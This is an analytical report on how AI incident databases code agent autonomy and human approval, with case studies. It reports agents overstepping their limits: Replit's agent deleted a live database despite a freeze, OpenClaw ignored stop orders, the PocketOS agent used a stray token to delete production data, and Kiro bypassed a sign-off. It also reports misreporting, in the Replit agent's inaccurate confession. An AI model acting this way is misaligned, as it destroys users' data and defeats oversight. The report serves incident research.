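Applications with several agents are even harder to grade. Cihon and colleagues describe two, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent involves a person but the agents that carry out the work do not. They gave Dream Team the highest grade for autonomy from human input and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but supplies the main input in GraphRAG. A coder with less information could easily reverse the two grades. They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval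 only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and suggest the answer might depend on which actions require approval.

### A design level as evidence about an event

All of these scales describe how a system divides work with a person, and the product grades describe what the system's settings or code permit. They measure configured autonomy. An incident coder who wants to measure exercised autonomy has to grade an event instead. Inspecting the code is not enough for that, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses real-time responses to users, among other things.

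Design levels can still narrow the possibilities when the coder knows the settings in force at the time. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer table. If its log shows that auto-approve was on, the coder knows that the command didn't require approval and only has to find out whether anyone was watching. If the permission prompt was on, someone should have seen a request before the deletion, and an investigator would want to know whether a person approved it or the agent got past the prompt.

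This reply is correct, but it requires the settings from the day of the incident. The AI Agent Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and a vendor can change a default in the next update. Similarly, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level, which a developer would have to renew whenever the agent's tools or operating environment changed, because a single new tool can alter when the agent needs to ask.

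## How existing incident databases define the autonomy field

Incident databases use their own shorter scales rather than adopting any of these design scales unchanged. A level can describe a whole system in one database and a person's part at a single moment in another. CSET, the Georgetown centre that coded some of the AI Incident Database's records, published two scales, CSETv0 and CSETv1. Kumar and colleagues wrote one for their Agent Incident Registry, and Wang and colleagues wrote one for their study of 695 incidents. The reporting framework that Perset and colleagues prepared for the OECD contains another.

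| Scheme | Categories, from least to most independent | What the level describes |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Low; medium; high (also unclear/unknown) | How the system functions in general |
| CSETv1 | Level 3, human in the loop; Level 2, human on the loop; Level 1, fully autonomous | How the system operated at the time of the incident |
| Agent Incident Registry | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | The highest independence shown in the event |
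| Wang and colleagues | Low; high | The role people held at the moment of failure |
| OECD reporting framework | No-action autonomy (human support); low (in the loop); medium (on the loop); high (out of the loop); other | The system's maximum |

### CSET's two scales

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines autonomy levels by who makes a decision and who carries it out. At low autonomy, the system offers support while a person both decides and acts. At medium autonomy, the system generates the decision and "a human oversees the resulting action". At high autonomy, no person takes part in carrying out the action. CSET's annotators coded 36 incidents as medium, 31 as high, 14 as low and 10 as "unclear".

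The annotators most often tagged these systems as decision support, autonomous driving or recommendation, and the three definitions suit such systems well enough. For example, a system that gives a judge a risk score before she sets bail clearly has low autonomy. But the scale has no obvious place for an approval step. When the email agent proposes to delete 300 messages and the consultant clicks "approve", she makes the decision and the agent carries it out. Low is wrong because she doesn't do the deleting. Medium is probably the best fit, although "oversees the resulting action" suggests someone watching a deletion already under way. A coder who reads the definitions literally could even choose high, since only the agent carried out the deletion.

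CSETv1 handles approval better. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the autonomy field's heading is a question about how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident". At Level 3, the system suggests decisions or actions and a person actively chooses to go ahead. At Level 2, the system decides or acts on its own while a person actively observes it and can override it in real time. At Level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.

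If the consultant approves a plan at six o'clock and goes home, the agent's work that evening is at Level 1 because her oversight isn't "simultaneous" with it. Reading the log the next morning doesn't change the level. CSET also specifies that the level doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine supplies the input, so typing the request doesn't put her in the loop.

Other cases depend on which version of the definitions a coder uses. The AI Incident Database also publishes the annotators' form, whose wording differs from the charts. In the form, Level 2 requires only that a person *can* observe and override the system. If the consultant has a live view and a stop button on her phone but is asleep, a coder could assign Level 2 under the form's wording but not under the charts'. The form's Level 3 is narrower than the charts'. It covers a system that gives information to a person and makes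 no decisions independently, which describes the judge's risk score better than an agent that picks out 300 messages and waits for a click.

Chatbots are even harder to code. If a man follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, one coder could enter Level 1 because nobody was supervising the chatbot, while another could enter Level 3 because the man chose to act on the advice. Each code has support in CSET's text, though the two are at opposite ends of the scale. The form also excludes simultaneous human "interaction" from Level 1, which seems to rule out that code for every live conversation.

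No one is resolving such questions now. CSET (2023, since updated) states that it applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The AI Incident Database held 1,505 incidents by June 2026, so roughly four in five have no CSETv1 level. The annotators also stopped before the 2025 accidents with coding agents that prompted much of the current interest in autonomy.

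### The Registry's four labels

Enkrypt AI's Agent Incident Registry held 487 records in September 2026. Every record has an autonomy code, according to the project's website. The coder enters the highest level of independent action shown in the event, regardless of how the vendor markets the product. If a company sells an "autonomous employee" but the agent in the incident had to ask before each payment, the record belongs under approval-gated copilot. A product sold as a copilot can likewise end up under fully autonomous. This is a good rule because a product's advertised independence is often the easiest fact to find, and vendors have reasons to exaggerate it.

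Kumar and colleagues mark the boundaries between levels with three examples. In the first, a user asks an office assistant a question, and the assistant automatically retrieves a malicious email that she never clicked on, which can then make it leak data. They code this as *assistant* because the user started the interaction and the system wasn't in charge of a continuing task. In the second, which they code as *semi-autonomous*, a coding agent issues several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task that its user delegated. In the third, which they code as *fully autonomous*, a social media bot runs in a continuous loop, choosing and publishing text in response to what it monitors, with no person checking the posts as they go out.

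Kumar and colleagues give no separate example of an *approval-gated copilot*. They reserve the level for configurations in which a consequential action or a tool connection requires explicit confirmation. Including tool connections makes the definition somewhat ambiguous. If the consultant clicks "allow" once to connect the agent to her mailbox, and the agent later deletes 300 messages without asking, she has confirmed only the connection. The rule about the highest level shown probably makes this semi-autonomous, but a coder who read only the copilot definition could miss that.

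Different facts separate the four labels, so moving up the scale doesn't always mean less human control over the harmful action. Assistant and semi-autonomous differ in whether the system had a continuing task. Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous differ mainly in whether a person delegated a bounded task or the system ran in a loop of its own. Only the approval-gated label depends on approval. In the malicious email example, the system is labeled an assistant, the lowest of the four, although nobody approved the retrieval or the leak. An approval-gated record ranks higher even though a person may have agreed to exactly what the agent did. Studies of human approval that use the Registry therefore can't assume that assistants are the most closely supervised group.

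The Registry's coders never entered "unknown" when coding autonomy for the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, which raises another doubt about the labels. They coded 83 as assistant, 25 as approval-gated copilot, 169 as semi-autonomous and 59 as fully autonomous. CSET's annotators, by comparison, marked 10 of 91 autonomy codes in CSETv0 as unclear. The Registry does allow unknowns in other fields, and for 390 of its 487 records the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed. Sources that reveal so little about safeguards seem unlikely to always reveal whether an agent had to ask for approval. Semi-autonomous is the natural choice when a report mentions neither a confirmation prompt nor a continuous loop, so some of the 169 records may have been given that label by default.

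The Registry also discloses a conflict of interest relevant to both collection and coding, since its authors' employer sells security products for agents. A correction process independent of the employer is planned, but it wasn't running when the data was frozen. A company that sells agent security benefits if agents appear to act dangerously on their own, so one might expect doubtful cases to get higher autonomy labels. There is no evidence that this happened, and outsiders can check each record against its linked source.

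### Two bands for 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues began with the names of systems in the AIAAIC repository. They checked more than 400 products against their definition of an agent and kept 98, then retrieved every incident involving those 98. They added incidents that carried an "agentic" tag or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and excluded 255. Of the excluded incidents, 135 involved no deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a failure that arose outside the interaction between the agent and the people around it.

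To find out what the search had missed, they screened 280 of the 2,775 incidents it hadn't retrieved, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 eligible incidents, so the 695 would be roughly three-quarters of the total. The missed incidents involve systems that nobody had tagged as agentic and whose names weren't on the product list, so their mix of autonomy levels could well be different.

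An incident is in the low band if the user directs the work or takes part in it, and is involved in each contribution the agent makes. It is in the high band if the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes what the agent has done. The consultant who clicks "approve" 300 times fits the high band better, because the agent chose the messages and planned the work, and all she does is approve. Her case also seems to meet the low-band definition because she is involved in every deletion.

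Wang and colleagues count chatbots and voice assistants as agents, so their low-autonomy band includes some surprising incidents. In one, Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple devices, condensed a news alert into a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. No one had a chance to intervene before the notification reached users. In another, an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee without the couple noticing. These incidents may be in the low band because each system did a single thing rather than a long task, but no person was involved, in any ordinary sense, in what either system did.

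### Collections without a field of their own

According to a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the OECD's incident monitor and the core MIT tracker, like the AIAAIC repository, have no explicit autonomy field. Perset and colleagues list the OECD monitor's fields, which include the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the industry, but not how independently the system acted.

The MIT tracker covers 1,600 incidents. Its harm severity ratings derive from CSET's taxonomy, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, but the tracker does not include CSET's autonomy field. None of the five taxonomies that MIT tested in June 2026 covers autonomy either.

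One of those five, the causal taxonomy, has a field that a hurried user could mistake for an autonomy field. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, this field records whether a human, an AI or something else is responsible for a risk. A coder could enter "AI" for the lost contracts whether the consultant was asleep, watching or clicking "approve", because in each version the agent misread the contracts as newsletters.

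An older national-security view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* does cover autonomy, as one of three characteristics of a threat, along with novelty and imminence. The Initiative reports from this view that incidents attributed to a "fully autonomous" system fell each year after 2022, and that the large majority involved "human-controlled" systems. The accompanying text defines neither term. The consultant's overnight agent could be human-controlled because she gave it the instruction, or fully autonomous because it ran while she was in bed. If "human-controlled" includes any system that a person set to work, it would cover nearly every scam and faked video, and the trend would have little to do with approval steps or supervision.

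The OECD's reporting framework would add an optional autonomy field to international reporting. Perset and colleagues selected 29 criteria and made seven mandatory, but autonomy isn't one of the seven. The person submitting the report, who could be the developer, a user or a member of the public, selects the system's "maximum autonomy level". This most naturally means the highest level the system can reach, so the consultant's agent would count as high if the product had any mode that ran unattended, even if she had turned on a confirmation prompt for every deletion. Perset and colleagues want the OECD's monitor to adopt the criteria, but in 2026 Kumar and colleagues still found no explicit autonomy field in the monitor.

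The OECD's autonomy levels come from a framework for classifying systems and can be assigned without an incident. For example, an OECD presentation (2022) grades the autonomy of credit scoring as "Medium (human on-the-loop)". That may fairly describe how banks use such systems, but it can't show whether a bank employee checked the system's output when a particular applicant was refused.

### What receives the level

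The schemes can disagree about an event even when every fact is known. For example, the email agent discussed earlier might label two contracts as newsletters while sorting email overnight, then ask the consultant's permission to delete the batch, which she gives in the morning.

A CSETv0 coder grades the system's usual way of working, which is to ask before deleting, and probably enters medium. A CSETv1 coder has to decide when the incident took place. The code is Level 3 if it took place at the deletion, because the consultant chose to proceed, and Level 1 if it took place during the sorting, because nobody was there. The Registry's rule gives priority to the most independent thing the agent did, which was to work through the night unattended, so the record is semi-autonomous even though the consultant approved the step that destroyed the contracts. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, the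 incident falls in the high band because the consultant was approving a proposal when the deletion went wrong. A person filling in the OECD's form would ignore the night's events and look up what the product can do.

CSETv1 is inconsistent about whether the autonomy field records how independently a system operated during the incident or how independently it could operate. The field's heading refers to the time of the incident, but the explanation beneath it defines autonomy as "an AI's capability to operate independently". A coder who follows that definition literally could enter Level 1 for an agent that was able to run alone but waited for permission.

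Wang and colleagues code autonomy at the moment of failure. This suits a database about the human's role, but it needs a rule for cases like this one, where the agent made its mistake at night and the damage followed in the morning. The simplest rule would be to code the last action before the harm and note that the consultant approved it relying on a wrong label.

Another difficulty is that 285 of the Registry's 487 records are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, not ordinary events. In many of these, a researcher will have set up the agent, chosen its permissions and decided whether to leave the confirmation prompts on, so the "highest independence shown" is partly the researcher's choice. A single record can also cover a whole campaign. If a malicious plug-in reaches 1,000 users, and 990 had to confirm each action while ten had switched the prompts off, the rule labels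 the record according to those ten.

### Converting one scheme into another

A researcher who wants more data might try to pool these collections. The closest matches to the Registry's labels would look something like this.

| Registry | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Low | Level 3 | Low |
| Approval-gated copilot | Medium | Level 3 | High |
| Semi-autonomous | Medium or high | Level 2 or Level 1 | High |
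| Fully autonomous | High | Level 1 | High |

The easiest mistake in combining CSETv0 and CSETv1 records is to overlook that their scales can run in opposite directions. Many analysts would store CSETv0's low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, but CSETv1 uses 1 for fully autonomous and 3 for a human in the loop. Unless analysts reverse one scale, the 31 high-autonomy CSETv0 incidents are grouped with those that had a human in the loop, and the 14 low-autonomy incidents with the fully autonomous ones. That puts 45 of the 81 CSETv0 incidents with a definite level (56%) at the wrong end of the scale. The 36 medium incidents are coded 2 in either direction, so the combined table would look quite normal.

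Reversing the numbers doesn't make the two CSET scales equivalent, because CSETv0's medium can include both approving an action and overseeing it, which CSETv1 separates. CSETv1 assigns Level 3 when a person approves a deletion beforehand and Level 2 when a person watches it happen. The 36 medium incidents would therefore have to be divided between these levels, and the medium code alone isn't enough to do that.

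"Low" also means different things in different schemes. In CSETv0 it means that a person decides and acts. The OECD calls its equivalent "no-action autonomy" and uses "low" for a system with a human in the loop, which in CSETv0 would often be medium. For Wang and colleagues, "low" means that the user takes part in each contribution, but in practice it includes the darts notification. CSETv1's definitions would put that notification at Level 1, the most autonomous, because the software sent it without human oversight. An approved deletion is high for Wang and colleagues but Level 3, the least autonomous, in CSETv1. The two schemes therefore rank these two incidents in opposite orders, so no choice of cut-off can reconcile them.

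Some categories in one scheme have no counterpart in another. CSET's scales don't distinguish a bounded task that a user delegated from a loop that runs indefinitely, which is the main difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous in the Registry. CSETv1 does distinguish a watched agent from an unwatched one, but the Registry's semi-autonomous category covers both. Wang and colleagues' high band includes delegators, approvers and observers, so it overlaps with all three of CSETv1's levels. One of their examples is a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes of Autopilot. If he had been paying attention to the road, CSETv1's level would arguably have changed from 1 to 2, but the incident could still have been in the high band.

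A few conversions hold fairly well in one direction. Most records coded as fully autonomous in the Registry should be Level 1 in CSETv1, because a system that publishes in a loop without human approval rarely has someone watching each post. The reverse doesn't follow, since Level 1 also includes a coding agent that finishes a bounded task while its user is away. To go beyond these conversions, a researcher would have to recode the incidents from the source reports under a single set of definitions. The existing labels would still help the researcher find the records and spot new codes that look odd.

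## What public accounts reveal about human approval

Recoding an incident from its source reports works only if the reports contain the facts that the code depends on. A coder who asks whether a human was involved will almost always get a yes, because somebody gave the agent its task. Five narrower questions are more useful:

- Was an approval step configured?
- Did the harmful action reach that step?
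- Did a person approve the action?
- Did that person understand what they were approving?
- Could anyone have stopped the action in time?

The agent asked for the consultant's approval, but she clicked "approve" 300 times without reading and didn't understand what she was agreeing to. When the agent built a mail filter overnight, the approval step was on, but the harmful action never reached it. Coding both cases simply as "yes" for human involvement would hide this difference. The question about stopping matters even when there is no approval step, because it helps coders decide whether anyone was on the loop.

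A coder should also mark how well the sources support each answer. An answer is *stated* if someone with direct knowledge gives it, *inferred* if it follows from other facts, *disputed* if accounts conflict, and *absent* if the sources leave the question open.

### Typed instructions and approval steps

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. The agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

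Lemkin had declared a code freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent's instructions banned further changes "without explicit permission". SFist (2025) quotes another instruction requiring the agent to show all proposed changes before implementing them.

These orders were only text in a conversation, and nothing forced the agent to wait for approval. SaaStr says a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time, and the service had no mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Probably no approval step was configured, but this is an inference, because no source lists the settings that were in force.

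Lemkin says he didn't approve the deletion. It is less clear whether he could have stopped it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reproduces a post in which he wonders whether the agent deleted the database "between my last session and now". This suggests he wasn't watching, though he may only have been describing when he noticed.

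Requiring human approval might not have saved the data. SaaStr admits that its team never expected the preview and live versions of the app to share one database. If the agent had asked to clear the preview database, Lemkin could have read the request carefully, approved it, and still lost the live records.

In the OpenClaw case, the requirement for human approval was also a typed instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails.

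Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have lost her latest instruction and reverted to its instructions for the test inbox. A real approval step would not have depended on what the agent retained from the conversation. The reports do not say whether OpenClaw offered such a step or whether Yue had switched it on.

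Yue was watching the agent, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. It kept going until she ran to the computer it was running on. She could override it, but only after it had deleted emails. A coder who enters "on the loop" because she was watching would miss that the commands she sent from her phone did not stop the agent.

Wang and colleagues explain that typed prohibitions are weak because the agent receives them through the same channel as its other instructions and weighs them against those instructions. A codebook should therefore count "ask me first" as an approval step only if something outside the model enforces it. Otherwise, a coder could label an incident approval-gated even though the agent did not have to wait for approval.

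### Two places to ask

In the PocketOS case, either the coding tool Cursor or the hosting company Railway could have prompted a person for approval. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and kept its data with Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a long first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work on a test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the live database.

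Both companies agree that Railway's API did not ask for confirmation before deleting. Crane complains about this, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API ran deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action, but the agent used the API.

Crane lists safeguards that Cursor advertises, including human approval for privileged operations, but he doesn't say which approval mode was on that afternoon. He also recounts an earlier case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in how Cursor enforced a read-only planning mode. Even a coder who knew the approval mode therefore couldn't assume that Cursor had enforced it.

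Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody told the agent to delete the database, but a person can approve an action without having asked for it. If Cursor had displayed the command and an employee had clicked "run", the agent would still have chosen the deletion by itself, as both men say it did. The employee might not have realized that the volume held live data, because the command identified it by a string of characters. More likely, nobody approved the command, since Crane describes no request for approval, but this is an inference.

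Accounts also differ on whether anyone was watching. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent during the deletion and could not stop it. Crane doesn't say in his own post that he was at the screen. Nine seconds was probably too short for anyone to intervene. Even so, under CSETv1 a coder who believes ICAEW might consider Level 2 (on the loop), while one who relies on Crane's post would enter Level 1.

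### Amazon and the second signature

According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the AIAAIC record, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug in December 2025. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

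In a public reply to press coverage in February 2026, Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI had caused it. The company also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting.

Both accounts point to the engineer's access, but they seem to differ on the approval step. In the AIAAIC version, a sign-off existed and the agent evaded it. If the access controls were wrong from the start, as Amazon maintains, the sign-off may never have applied to this change. Wang and colleagues describe the sign-off as bypassed in one sentence and as satisfied by the engineer's standing in another.

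The public accounts don't show whether anyone approved the deletion. If Kiro asked before deleting the environment, the engineer may have said yes, and the only missing safeguard was the second person. If someone had switched off Kiro's prompt, perhaps nobody approved anything. The label "user error" doesn't settle the question, because the error could have been a setting someone chose weeks earlier.

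The answers for the four cases look like this.

| Question | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was an approval step configured? | Probably not (inferred) | Unknown (absent) | Not at Railway (stated); unknown in Cursor (absent) | Sign-off normally required (stated); whether it covered this change (disputed) |
| Did the action reach it? | Does not arise | No request appeared (stated) | Unknown for Cursor (absent) | Unknown for Kiro's prompt (absent); sign-off (disputed) |
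| Did a person approve? | No (stated) | No (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Unknown (absent) |
| Did that person understand? | Does not arise | Does not arise | Probably does not arise (inferred) | Unknown (absent) |
| Could anyone have stopped it in time? | Probably not (inferred) | Only after 200 emails (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Unknown (absent) |

None of these accounts describes anyone approving the harmful action, with or without understanding it. They cannot show that careless approval is rare, because users may leave out an approval that embarrasses them, as the consultant did, and reporters are more likely to hear about an agent that ignored its orders. These four incidents also drew far more coverage than most, so a coder will probably find less information about an ordinary one.

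### The Replit case under each scheme

The Replit deletion shows how the missing answers affect a code. In the table below, the codes from Wang and colleagues and from Kumar and colleagues' Registry are as published. The others come from applying each scheme's definitions to the public facts.

| Scheme | Code | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 or higher | The agent acted without waiting for approval or a veto |
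| Feng and colleagues | Level 3, user as consultant | Lemkin could give detailed feedback, but the agent didn't stop for approval |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, AI as expert | The AI led the work with guidance from a person |
| CSETv0 | Medium or high | Whether Lemkin's usual role counts as overseeing the agent's actions |
| CSETv1 | Level 1 or Level 2 | Whether he was watching and could override the agent |
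| Agent Incident Registry | Semi-autonomous | The agent ran several commands without approval for each, within a delegated task |
| Wang and colleagues | High | The agent led the work |
| OECD reporting framework | Probably high | The most independent way the product could run |

The SAE levels cover only driving, so they don't apply. Grading applications as Cihon and colleagues did requires access to the code.

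Feng and colleagues' scale gives the oddest result. It puts Replit's agent, which wiped a live database without asking, at Level 3, the middle of the scale. At Level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent must stop before consequential actions, which Replit's didn't do. At Level 5 the user is an observer with no control except an off switch, but Lemkin could send the agent as many messages as he liked. The scale describes how a designer meant to involve the user, so it has no level for an agent that takes detailed feedback and then ignores it.

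CSETv1's definitions are clear enough here, but the level depends on whether Lemkin was watching, and his posts don't establish that. Two careful coders could enter different levels because they guessed differently.

The Registry's code depends on the deletion having happened within a task Lemkin delegated. He had delegated the project as a whole, but during a freeze he had withdrawn permission to change anything, so it is hard to say which delegated task the deletion belonged to. Semi-autonomous is probably still the least bad choice, since "fully autonomous" would fit no better when the agent wasn't running in a continuous loop of its own.

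No scheme in the table records that Lemkin had forbidden the action. Most of the codes would be the same if he had allowed the agent to make any change and left it unattended. An autonomy level describes how the agent and the person divided the work, but it doesn't show whether the agent kept to that division. A reader who takes "high autonomy" to mean that the user chose to leave the agent alone would be wrong about Lemkin.

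### An incident without an ordinary user

In each of the four cases, someone wanted a piece of work done, but that isn't true of every incident. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website that July, during an evaluation by the company. The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

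Scales based on the user's role are hard to apply here because no one is clearly the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but in an automated test that could be a script working through a list of tasks, and a script can't meaningfully be a collaborator or an observer. The researcher who designed the evaluation may not have known that this run was taking place, and the police who received the tip had no part in directing the model. Two coders who must each choose a user role may therefore base it on different parties.

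CSETv1 works better here because it covers oversight by anyone at the time of the incident. The long delay suggests that nobody was watching closely when the model sent the tip, so Level 1 is a reasonable inference. A question about approval would also make sense, since the evaluation could have required a person to agree before the model submitted anything to an outside website. Coders can answer both questions when there is no user, as long as they are allowed to record that no person was overseeing or approving the model's actions.

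### Which evidence deserves more weight

Logs are the best evidence when they include the settings in force. A complete log would show whether the agent asked for approval, who answered, and how long they took. It couldn't show whether the person understood the request, although an answer within half a second would strongly suggest they didn't. None of the four cases has a complete public log. Lemkin and Yue published screenshots, and Crane published the command that deleted his data. These fragments are valuable, but in each case the injured party chose what to publish.

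Vendors know how their products work, and coders often need that knowledge to establish whether an approval step existed. But vendors also have an interest in how an incident is reported, so their admissions deserve more weight than their defences. Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's interface deleted data immediately, with no undo, is convincing because it hurts Railway. His remark that narrower access tokens were available is harder to assess, because it shifts part of the fault to the customer, and Crane maintains that every token gave full access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, was also frank, calling the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). He confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, which nobody doubted by then, but that doesn't establish what Lemkin had approved.

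The people operating an agent are a weaker source on how it was built but often a better one on their own actions, since only Yue, for example, knows what she typed on her phone. Operators can still be vague, particularly when they're upset. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, but in The Register's article they follow a complaint about a database full of invented people. If the warnings were about the invented people, they are evidence that he was frustrated with the agent, but not that he gave it an instruction about the live database.

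An agent's own "confession" is much weaker evidence than any of these. After the deletion, Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed in much the same words. A language model can produce a fluent apology whether or not it has an accurate record of what happened, and a leading question makes agreement more likely. Two of the agent's claims could be checked, and both look wrong. It told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks that included database changes. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but SaaStr dates the deletion to the ninth day of building.

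A coder can still use an agent's confession as a list of things to check. The message from Crane's agent quoted safety rules it was supposed to follow, and Crane reports that these match Cursor's documented language and his project's own rules. But the source of a fact is easy to lose. Tom's Hardware and SFist quote instructions from the Replit case that come from the agent's messages after the event, and a reader could easily mistake them for Lemkin's original orders. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, warns that some details rest on the chatbot's own report.

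The wording of headlines and summaries is the weakest evidence of human approval. "Rogue", "unsupervised" and "on its own" may mean that nobody approved the action, that nobody was watching, or only that the result was a surprise. One article on the OpenClaw case, *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*, calls Yue's typed instruction a "confirmation setting" in its subheading. A coder who trusted that subheading would conclude that a configured approval step had failed. The title's claim that her entire inbox was deleted is also doubtful, since other reports put the loss at more than 200 emails.

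Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and many outlets repeated it, but they all relied on Yue's account. TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened, and more articles based on the same thread would add little evidence.

The first accounts of an incident go out while people are still working out what happened. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but it is dated the day Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after his own data was deleted, when he had only a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data. A coder who reads only the earliest report may code the autonomy level correctly but the harm incorrectly, or the reverse.

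This order depends on the question. A vendor's technical account is usually better than a user's for establishing whether an approval step existed, but the user is better placed to say whether they clicked "approve", unless the vendor has the log. It therefore makes sense to record a source for each answer rather than one confidence rating for the whole record.

### What a product's name leaves open

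Products' default settings change, so coders who lack evidence about an incident may miscode it if they look up the product and assume its default. The controls on Replit's agent, for example, differ depending on the month. Replit had no planning-only mode when the agent deleted Lemkin's database. Masad promised one afterwards, and Tessl later described the finished version, in which the agent can discuss the code but not alter it.

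Users also change the settings themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. A coder who assumed the default for every story that mentioned Claude Code would be wrong for a large minority of sessions, and more often for experienced users.

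Assuming that a session did not use automatic approval would probably be wrong more often for incidents than for sessions in general. Suppose that 30% of all sessions run on automatic approval, and that these sessions are three times as likely as the others to end in a reportable accident. For every 70 accidents in the other sessions, there would then be 30 × 3 = 90 in sessions with automatic approval. Those sessions would account for 56% of accidents (90 of 160), even though most sessions don't use automatic approval. The factor of three is made up, and nobody knows the real one, so usage figures can't establish whether a particular incident involved automatic approval.

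Users may also keep watching an agent after they turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A coder who learned that automatic approval was on would still have to find out whether the user was watching.

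### How often sources are silent

For 390 of the Registry's records (80%), the sources don't show how any safeguard performed. The other 97 cover every kind of safeguard, including filters and access limits, so even fewer show how an approval step performed. Because so much of this information is missing, Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their quantitative analysis. Their rule for missing information is sound. If a source doesn't mention a guardrail, the coder enters "unknown" rather than assuming there was none.

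Other facts are even scarcer. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 records. They also found too little on how much authority the agent held and whether its actions were reversible. These gaps make it harder to infer answers to the five questions. For instance, a coder who knew that an agent's account couldn't delete anything without a second signature could infer that a deletion had either reached an approval step or bypassed one.

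The same shortage led Wang and colleagues to settle for two bands. They acknowledge that this gives the same code to a user who approved a plan in advance and one who saw only a summary afterwards, although only the first could have stopped the agent before it acted.

The problem is older than the current agents. Wang and colleagues say that the interaction between people and the system is among the least consistently recorded parts of an incident entry. They cite *Why We Need to Know More*, a study of documentation practices that Turri and Dzombak published in 2023, two years before the Replit deletion.

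Some of the missing facts are probably in the original sources but are lost when others summarize them. The AI Incident Database's two-sentence summary of the PocketOS case covers the agent, the model, the token, the deletion and the recovery, but not whether Cursor or Railway asked for confirmation. Crane and Abdelwahab had both said whether Railway did, so a coder could find that in their accounts, but she would have to ask PocketOS about Cursor.

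## How consistently coders assign autonomy levels

When a news story omits whether a person approved an agent's action, coders have to infer it, and they may reach different answers. Apart from Cihon and colleagues' test on ten applications, two studies have measured agreement on autonomy. Wang and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between two researchers who coded agent incidents as low or high autonomy. A CSET survey found that members of the public usually disagreed about how autonomous a system was, even when given a clear description. Wang and colleagues' researchers had to make only one coarse distinction, using a codebook they had written themselves, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

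### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who guess will sometimes enter the same code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of records that received the same code from both coders. Chance agreement is the share that would match if both coders kept their own mix of codes but assigned them to records at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding up the results.

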